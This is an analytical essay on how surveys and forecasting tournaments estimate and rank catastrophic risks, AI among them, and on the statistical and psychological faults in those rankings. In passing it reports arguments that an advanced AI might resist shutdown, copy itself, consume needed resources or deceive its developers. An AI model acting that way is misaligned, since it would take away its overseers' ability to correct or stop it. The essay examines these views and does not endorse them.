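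The Institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, before and after the tournament, despite the superforecasters' lower probability for AI. The Institute then asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded compared with what governments and charities already spend on other threats.

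### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check

An organiser can't pay people in 2100 for forecasts they made in 2022, and nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly because results come slowly and good early signs are hard to find. They argue for reciprocal scoring, which the Institute used for dates after 2030.

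Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. More accurate predictions of the others' answers earned a higher score. Suppose the targets were the final median forecasts for extinction from AI, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. A participant who guessed 0.5% and 2.5% would score higher than one who guessed 3% and 10%, whatever they personally believed.

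Scoring people on how well they predict a group's forecasts gives them a reason to work hard if they expect everyone else to be looking for the truth. The best way to predict a careful group is to study the same evidence and listen to its arguments, and someone who answered at random would do badly. The scores are available within months.

But reciprocal scoring can't reward a person for being right when everyone else is wrong. If one participant had found a sound argument for a much higher risk and persuaded nobody, she would still have earned the most by predicting the others' low figures. Her score also didn't depend on her own forecast, so she had no financial reason to misreport it, or to think about it any harder than predicting the others required.

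People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group. The five AI experts in the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3% and the chance of extinction at 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% among all the AI experts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth put these chances at 1.82% and 0.088%.

Some evidence suggests that people who score well in this way also forecast well over short periods, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may just know one another's habits.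 High scorers also gave lower estimates for every other threat, so their scores are not a reason to rank AI lower relative to those threats.

### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much over four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing the best arguments.

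Some views changed, but the changes left the groups further apart. Between the first survey and the last, superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the experts' estimate rose slightly. Half of the 14 biorisk experts had stopped answering by the last survey, so part of the rise may be due to which experts remained.

In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking people to work on at least 15 questions each and encouraging them to take on more. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.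 His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred them to a researcher's work on the subject.

Other participants described similar frustrations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wished he could have called people to go through their assumptions. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which must have left many discussions with only one side.

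These complaints are plausible, but a better format might still not have brought the groups to agree, because they disagreed about several separate steps in the argument. Those who saw a high risk pointed to rapid recent progress and expected companies to give AI control of important systems because it would be efficient. They thought an advanced system might act to prevent its own shutdown or use up resources that people need. Their opponents replied that progress might depend on breakthroughs nobody has made, that AI systems would have no ill intent, and that governments would keep them away from critical systems because of the danger. Some expected AI to help researchers make AI safe.

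A survey after the tournament helps show which steps mattered most. The Institute asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The first row gives the earlier tournament forecasts of the people who answered this survey:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
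| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Most of the disagreement between the groups must be about what happens after AGI exists, because the experts' figure for 2100 was still six times the superforecasters' even when the question settled when AGI would arrive. The gap narrowed over the longer period, for which the experts' figure was little more than twice the superforecasters'.

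### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a longer discussion with fewer people, on AI risk alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which ran in the spring of 2023 and led to a report in 2024.

The Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts it found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups is wider than the gap between typical experts and superforecasters.

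Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what changed their estimates.

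Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable. They gave it a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%.

The groups differed much more about how quickly such systems would transform the world. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI. The worried group observed that many other large mammals died out when humans reached most continents, and concluded that a less intelligent species is in danger once a more intelligent one appears.

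The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. Someone who expects AI to go badly in 2600 would give a much lower estimate for this century than someone who expects it in 2060, though both consider AI dangerous.

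The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said such a demonstration would change their views more than theory did. If testers found nothing, the worried group would become less concerned. But the Institute calculated that one of the strongest cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

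The groups also disagreed about what counts as a good argument. The worried participants gave more weight to theories with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such reasoning predicts much. One commenter defended the worried side, noting that anyone who predicts something new has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can just cite history. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the reason for making them. This second point supports starting with a low estimate but doesn't establish how low, since extinction is unlikely at either 2% or 0.1%.

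### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament compares them with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved:

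| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000.

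Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Neither group's members beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts helped, but the group medians still showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That advantage would disappear if something unprecedented happened, which is the case that matters most for catastrophic risk.

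### Should the missed forecasts raise estimates of AI risk?

The best argument for raising the superforecasters' low estimates is that they depended partly on an expectation of slow AI progress, and progress has been faster than that. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction rose more than fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who has since become more confident that AGI will arrive by then should move towards the higher figure.

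The superforecasters' own answers suggest that if they became certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 should rise to about 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption. It might rise further if AGI seemed likely to come decades before 2070, because researchers would have less time to make it safe. But faster progress alone would not raise a typical superforecaster's estimate to that of a typical AI expert.

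It could change the ranking much more easily. AI would overtake nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' list of catastrophes if its probability rose from 2.13% to just over 4%, which is less than double, and the nuclear figure stayed the same. If the chance of an AI catastrophe rose by as much as the chance of extinction did, it would reach about 9%.

One argument against any increase is that an AI that can solve mathematics problems is not necessarily a threat to humanity. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century and still saw little danger of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute also invited a few of the tournament's forecasters back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original views, according to Astral Codex Ten.

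The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters because they generally expect technology to advance quickly, not because they understand AI better. They expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

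The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates, but it doesn't support the experts' high ones. The test also combined accuracy across all topics, so it can't show whether people who were right about AI were more worried about it.

On balance, the results justify a modest increase in the estimates of people who thought the risk from AI was low because they expected it to advance slowly. They give much less reason to change to people who expected rapid progress but doubt that AI would, or could, kill most people. The next set of questions will provide more evidence when it resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

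In the forum debate *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant objected that some excellent forecasters outside the tournament, such as the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI much higher than the tournament's superforecasters did. Another thought the experts' median was probably higher than their field's as a whole, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. Both objections seem right, and they suggest that the gap between typical experts and good forecasters may be smaller than it was in the tournament.

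### Later forecasts of single threats

The Institute has since studied nuclear war and AI-assisted biology separately. In *Can humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*, 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%.

The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. An event that kills at least 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills at least 800 million in the same period, and five extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. The participants may have been different people, and they answered at different times. Still, their estimate for the milder event was about half as high, so the twofold gap between nuclear weapons and AI in the tournament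 is too small to rely on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how large language models might affect biological risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology.

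These figures can't be added to the tournament's ranking, because the minimum death toll for the epidemic is a fraction of 1% of the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe. But they do provide an estimate of how much AI could worsen another threat, which the tournament's separate entries for AI and pathogens don't show. If the annual risk were 1.5%, four fifths of it would come from the change in AI's abilities.

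## How far surveyed rankings can be trusted

Several faults affect more than one of these exercises. Some are statistical and would remain even if every respondent knew everything about AI. The rest come from how people judge danger and from who agrees to answer.

### Ranks that are too close to call

If the World Economic Forum had surveyed another 1,105 people from the same network, its average ratings would have differed slightly. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are. It equals the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average) divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, 1,105 raters give a standard error of about 0.045. The average from a random sample of that size would usually fall within two standard errors, or 0.09 points, of the average for the whole network.

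Comparing two risks requires a wider margin because both averages contain error. If the errors are unrelated, the gap has to reach about 0.125 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin is probably a little smaller, perhaps 0.09, because the same people rate both risks, and those who give everything high marks raise both averages. But if 33 risks were spread evenly over two points, adjacent risks would be only 0.06 apart, and the gaps between adjacent risks from fifth to 19th place in the ten-year ranking are even smaller. AI came fifth, but it could easily have come sixth or seventh in a second survey.

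The largest differences are too big to be sampling error. AI's score is 1.78 points higher on the ten-year question than on the two-year question, a gap of dozens of standard errors.

Sampling error affects votes as well as ratings. AI's 4% of 1,302 votes has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so its share could easily have been anywhere from 3% to 5%, a range that covers sixth to tenth place in the published results. Results for smaller groups are less certain. Among the 139 respondents under 30, the standard error of an average rating is about 0.13, nearly three times that for the whole sample, so chance alone can move a risk several places in their top ten.

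The standard error covers only random sampling error, and the Forum didn't choose its respondents at random. If members of its network rate the risk from AI half a point higher than the world's risk specialists would, surveying ten times as many members would shrink the standard error but not the half-point difference. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than 2 million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and people who disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

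People are also inconsistent from one occasion to the next. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes how much experts' judgements of identical cases vary in law, finance and geopolitical forecasting. A survey organiser could measure this inconsistency by asking some respondents the same questions again a month later.

The best remedy for sampling error is to publish a range of ranks for each risk. To find it, the organiser draws 1,105 respondents at random from its own data, allowing repeats, ranks the risks, and does this thousands of times. If AI came between fourth and eighth in 95% of the draws, the organiser would print "4th–8th". No equally simple method corrects for an unrepresentative sample, but a small random survey of specialists would at least show how far their opinions differ from the network's.

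### Splitting and merging threats

Someone who worries about AI can choose any of several of the Forum's headings. In the vote for the most likely crisis of 2026, misinformation received 7%, AI 4% and cyber insecurity 3%. Their total of 14% is the same share as armed conflict, which came second.

Not all of the 14% can be treated as concern about AI. The World Economic Forum defines misinformation to include false, manipulated and fabricated content from any source, and cyber insecurity to include ransomware, data theft and online fraud. Neither definition mentions AI, and both problems existed long before chatbots, so a respondent who voted for either entry may not have been thinking about AI. If AI was the reason for half of the misinformation votes and a third of the cyber votes, the combined figure would be about 8.5%, roughly level with extreme weather in third place.

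Merging only the AI-related entries would also be unfair. Extreme weather, critical change to Earth systems, resource shortages, biodiversity loss and pollution also add up to 14%. Armed conflict includes civil wars, coups and terrorism, and would rank lower if the Forum listed them separately.

Splitting a threat into several entries affects rankings differently depending on the method. In a vote, this divides the threat's support, so each part ranks lower than the whole would. In a survey where people rate every entry, the parts don't compete for points, so a threat that respondents consider severe may take several high places and push everything else down, as the environmental risks do in the Forum's ten-year ranking.

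Splitting a threat into parts can raise its total in a probability forecast because of the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed one group a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including battery problems, fuel problems and "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several of the main branches. The first group gave "all other problems" a probability of about 8%. The second group should have given it about 47% to cover the missing branches, but gave it only about 14%. A threat with its own entry may therefore receive more probability than it would under "other".

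A preset list can also remind people of threats they would not have named themselves. According to Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs opinion surveys, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI in an earlier survey that let them answer in their own words. Open questions are biased too, towards whatever people happen to be thinking about.

Organisers could reduce the problem by asking about outcomes and causes separately. After rating misinformation, for example, respondents could estimate how much of the harm would disappear if AI systems stopped improving. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in its study of AI and biology, when it asked how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI passed certain tests. Readers could use such answers to add up AI's contribution without attributing every fake video and stolen password to it.

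### How grids misorder risks

Analysts call a grid like the one in the British register a risk matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of these grids to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and the belief that they work when data are scarce. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox examined them mathematically and found that they can put risks in the wrong order. He calculated that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps under a tenth, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

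The errors arise because a grid gives every risk in a band the same score. In the British register's bands for likelihood and deaths, a 6% chance of 210 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 3 and 4. The first risk scores higher, but its expected death toll is about 13, compared with 49 for the second.

The results can be even worse when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely. Suppose a grid splits likelihood into two bands at 50% and losses into two bands at £50 million. It rates a risk "medium" if one measure is in the upper band and "low" if neither is. Suppose also that, for every risk on the list, the percentage chance and the loss in millions of pounds add up to 75.

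| Risk | Chance | Loss | Grid rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | £15 million | Medium | £9 million |
| Q | 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |
| R | 30% | £45 million | Low | £13.5 million |
| S | 20% | £55 million | Medium | £11 million |

Every risk rated "low" on the grid has a larger expected loss than every risk rated "medium". Someone who used the grid to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Global threats fit this pattern fairly well, since storms and fraud are common and extinction is at most a remote possibility.

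The British grid is better designed than this example. The limits between its bands rise by a factor of five for both likelihood and deaths, so adding the two scores gives a rough guide to expected deaths. If two totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total has at least as many expected deaths, provided neither risk is in an open-ended band. Multiplying the scores would lose this advantage. A likelihood of 5 with an impact of 1 represents similar expected deaths to a likelihood of 3 with an impact of 3, but the products are 5 and 9.

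Additional bands would help separate the worst events, which all fall in the open-ended top band, but publishing the estimates themselves, with ranges, would be better. Some evidence suggests that officials would learn from this. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, asks its participants for probabilities. It cites a four-year geopolitical forecasting experiment as evidence that pushing experts to give a number yields useful information that their words alone would not. That experiment covered ordinary political events, so it doesn't establish that anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

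### Mean, median and geometric mean

If nine of ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, the median is 0.1%, the mean is 2.1%, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, is about 0.2%. If all ten put the chance of an equally bad pandemic at 1%, AI ranks above the pandemic by the mean but below it by the median or geometric mean.

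| Way of combining | AI | Pandemic | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | Pandemic |
| Geometric mean | 0.2% | 1% | Pandemic |
| Mean | 2.1% | 1% | AI |

Nobody changed their mind between the rows, but AI moved from second to first.

The median suits an organiser who thinks an extreme answer is probably a mistake or a joke. It would still be 0.1% if the tenth expert had said 90% instead of 20%. The mean makes sense if any of the ten might be right and nobody can tell which. There is then a one in ten chance that the true figure is 20%, and a planner who wants to limit expected deaths should take that chance seriously even though nine experts disagree.

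Using the geometric mean makes sense if people err by multiples, so that an answer ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. This seems reasonable for tiny probabilities, but the geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who picks an extremely small number. If one of the nine had said one in a billion, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.17% to 0.04%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

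Careless answers tend to raise the mean. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect". A person whose considered view is 0.1% can easily write 1% or 5% by mistake, but can't be more than 0.1 percentage points too low, because the scale stops at zero. People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100%. Averaging doesn't remove these errors.

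Forecasters sometimes correct for this caution by moving the average further towards 0 or 100%, which they call extremizing. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* gives a common formula:

t(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the group's estimate, t(p) is the corrected estimate, and an analyst chooses δ and γ. With both set to 1, the estimate stays the same. With δ at 1 and γ at 2, a group estimate of 70% becomes 84%, and the ten experts' mean of 2.1% becomes 0.05%. Corrections of this type usually make forecasts more accurate, but they can make them worse when most people are wrong, because they move the estimate further in the majority's direction. Nobody knows whether the majority is wrong about AI catastrophe, and the correction could reduce the estimate more than fortyfold.

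No single average suits every purpose. The tournament's published figures are medians, which describe a typical participant well but give a budget planner little idea of how worried the most worried quarter were. If organisers publish all the individual answers, without names, readers can combine them as they choose and check whether AI's rank changes.

### The format of the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates its extinction questions. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The Institute then gave the same group a list of known probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

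| Question | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the Institute's research director, about why the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Karger said that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

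The second survey's answers aren't necessarily better than the first's. When the Institute removed the smallest probabilities from its list of examples, several people chose the smallest one left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number to express that, which on a percentage scale is 1 or 2. The Institute also changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time, so nobody can say how much each affected the answers.

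The ranking of threats may be more reliable than the numbers. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of the total extinction risk in the first survey and 50% in the second, although both figures had fallen by a factor of more than 500,000. If a new survey format shrinks every intuitive estimate by roughly the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. But it would still invalidate comparisons between intuitive estimates and risks that scientists calculated, such as asteroid impact, because only the intuitive estimates would change.

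By September 2024 the Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups think about probabilities more often than the public does and had months to consider their estimates, so the format probably affects them less. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' estimate for AI by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their 0.38% would become about one in 160,000.

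The format of risk estimates also affects how people read a ranking. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "a 5% chance" less worrying than "1 in 20 people", and "1 in 20" less worrying than the same proportion written with larger numbers, such as "5 in 100". It advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X" when X varies, which is how Toby Ord presented most of his estimates. The differences between his estimates are much easier to see as chances in a million: 100,000 for AI, about 33,000 for engineered pandemics, 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 for asteroids or comets.

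Researchers can find out which format works best by testing several on questions with known answers. Karger described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on how people estimate low and middling probabilities. As an example, he asked his interviewer to guess an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, which official statistics record. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low probabilities among the Institute's research aims. Until the Institute has such methods, a careful organiser would ask each question in two formats and publish both results.

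### Dangers that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, had people listen to lists of men's and women's names. The women were more famous in some lists and the men in others, but the more famous group always had slightly fewer names. Of 99 people who compared the numbers, 80 wrongly thought that group had more.

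The same thing happens when people judge causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed around 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) found a similar imbalance in two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together.

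The effect could explain why infectious diseases rose and fell in the Forum's rankings with COVID-19. It could raise or lower AI's ranking, because films and news stories make an AI disaster easy to imagine but nobody has lived through one. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn about a small chance by watching outcomes, instead of reading a description, tend to choose as if it were smaller than it is. Many of them watch too few outcomes to see the rare event. Similarly, an engineer who has used AI every day for three years without a disaster may underestimate the chance of one.

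Warning people about the bias doesn't help much. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants about it and asked them to avoid it, but these participants' answers were no better. Giving people the statistics before they answer works better, and a survey organiser can do this for pandemics, wars and eruptions. For AI, the organiser could supply only counts of smaller incidents, and respondents would have to decide how much to infer from those counts about a catastrophe.

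### Experts outside their own subject

The Forum gives every rating equal weight, whatever the respondent's field. Evidence suggests that this matters less than one would expect. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock (2005) collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Those forecasting in their own specialty were hardly more accurate than those forecasting outside it, so well-informed outsiders seemed to know most of what was useful for prediction.

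Tetlock's outsiders were still professionals who followed world affairs, and his questions were about events such as elections and economic growth. The question of how an AI system might deceive its developers is more technical, and someone who knows about it only from headlines is more exposed to the availability effect. The tournament's results are mixed, since outsiders agreed with the nuclear specialists about catastrophe but not about extinction, which depends more on the science of smoke and climate.

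Organisers can easily deal with this by publishing specialists' and outsiders' answers separately. If the two groups agree, it doesn't matter how the organiser weights them. If they disagree, readers at least learn that the ranking depends on which group they believe.

### Specialists who chose their threat

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. If 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the rest put it at 1%, their average estimate is 2.9%. But if half of the more worried group and a tenth of the others reply to a survey, it will have 500 answers of 20% and 900 of 1%, which average 7.8%. The organiser would see a response rate of 14% and have no way of detecting the error. The response rate in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was 17%.

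In this example the median is 1% with or without the bias. It would rise to 20% only if worried researchers were more than nine times as likely to reply as the others. Medians therefore offer some protection against volunteers with extreme views, but none if everyone in the field entered it because they were worried.

Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts for AI would be. The researchers think this would happen if people look for evidence that confirms their views and feel freer to do so when no result will embarrass them soon. The first finding has a more charitable explanation, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2025. The second is harder to explain this way, because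 misjudging other people's forecasts is an error whatever AI does later.

Selection doesn't prove specialists wrong. Astronomers who search for asteroids presumably care about them more than other people do, and their figures are still the best available because anyone can check them. Strong arguments for concern might also have drawn researchers to AI safety. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since people who build AI for a living could lose money and reputation if the public decides it is dangerous.

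The best way to avoid hearing mainly from people interested in the topic is to choose participants from a complete list, such as every author at a conference, and pay them enough that uninterested people reply too. The organiser can then telephone a few dozen of those who didn't reply and ask them one question. If they give much lower figures than the people who replied, the organiser can estimate how far off the published result is.

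### Delphi and Cooke's method

Two established procedures are meant to address several of these faults together. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously and then revise their estimates, so a famous professor can't easily dominate. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360.

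Nobody could check whether the true number lay between 167 and 360, and a group can converge on a wrong answer. Delphi's record is fairly good where researchers could check the answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments comparing it with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many participants in such experiments were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists answering questions about extinction.

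The tournament resembled Delphi in some ways. Its two groups still disagreed widely at the end, but the figures Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris are slightly encouraging. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger warned that news during the tournament might have caused some of the change. He also suggested that the two groups might agree on policies, such as who should be liable for damage that AI does, even if they never agree on probabilities.

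Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers perhaps 10 or 20 test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low number that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle number that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between her low and high numbers.

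Cooke's method gives each expert two scores. The accuracy score is high if the true answers fall inside and outside her ranges about as often as her stated probabilities imply. The information score is high if her ranges are narrow, so experts can't do well by giving very wide ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get her weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a minimum usually get zero weight, so they still take part but their answers don't affect the result.

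Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the studies when the same test questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. That comparison favors performance weighting, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged the result on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33, which would be very unlikely if the two approaches were equally good. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, but its accuracy score was somewhat lower than that of equal weighting.

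Cooke's method would replace an arbitrary choice between averages with a rule, but the combined estimate for the ten experts above could still fall almost anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. If the expert who said 20% failed the test, the estimate would be 0.1%. If she did well enough to earn half the weight, it would be about 10%. How far to trust the estimate would then depend on whether the test questions measured the right skill.

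It is doubtful that accuracy on short-term questions shows whose forecasts of AI risk deserve more weight. Experts could excel at questions that are easy to write, such as those about next year's benchmark scores, the price of computing power or the number of reported cyber attacks, and still have no special insight into whether an AI system would kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, and that accuracy had almost no relation to beliefs about long-run risk. Weighting forecasts by those results would have left the disagreement about extinction roughly unchanged.

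Training may help with the more ordinary errors. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reviews research on calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen, and finds broad support for the claim that people can improve their calibration markedly in a short time. Trainees learn from quick feedback on many questions. This should help them tell 60% from 80%, but they could not get enough feedback to learn to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, because an event with a 0.1% chance happens only about once in 1,000 questions.

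Both procedures are more promising for the separate steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Experts could estimate how much AI speeds up a cyber attack, how often a warning system that uses AI raises a false alarm, or what share of laboratory tasks a novice can complete with AI's help. Researchers can measure each of these within a year or two, so experts could check their estimates and improve the next ones.
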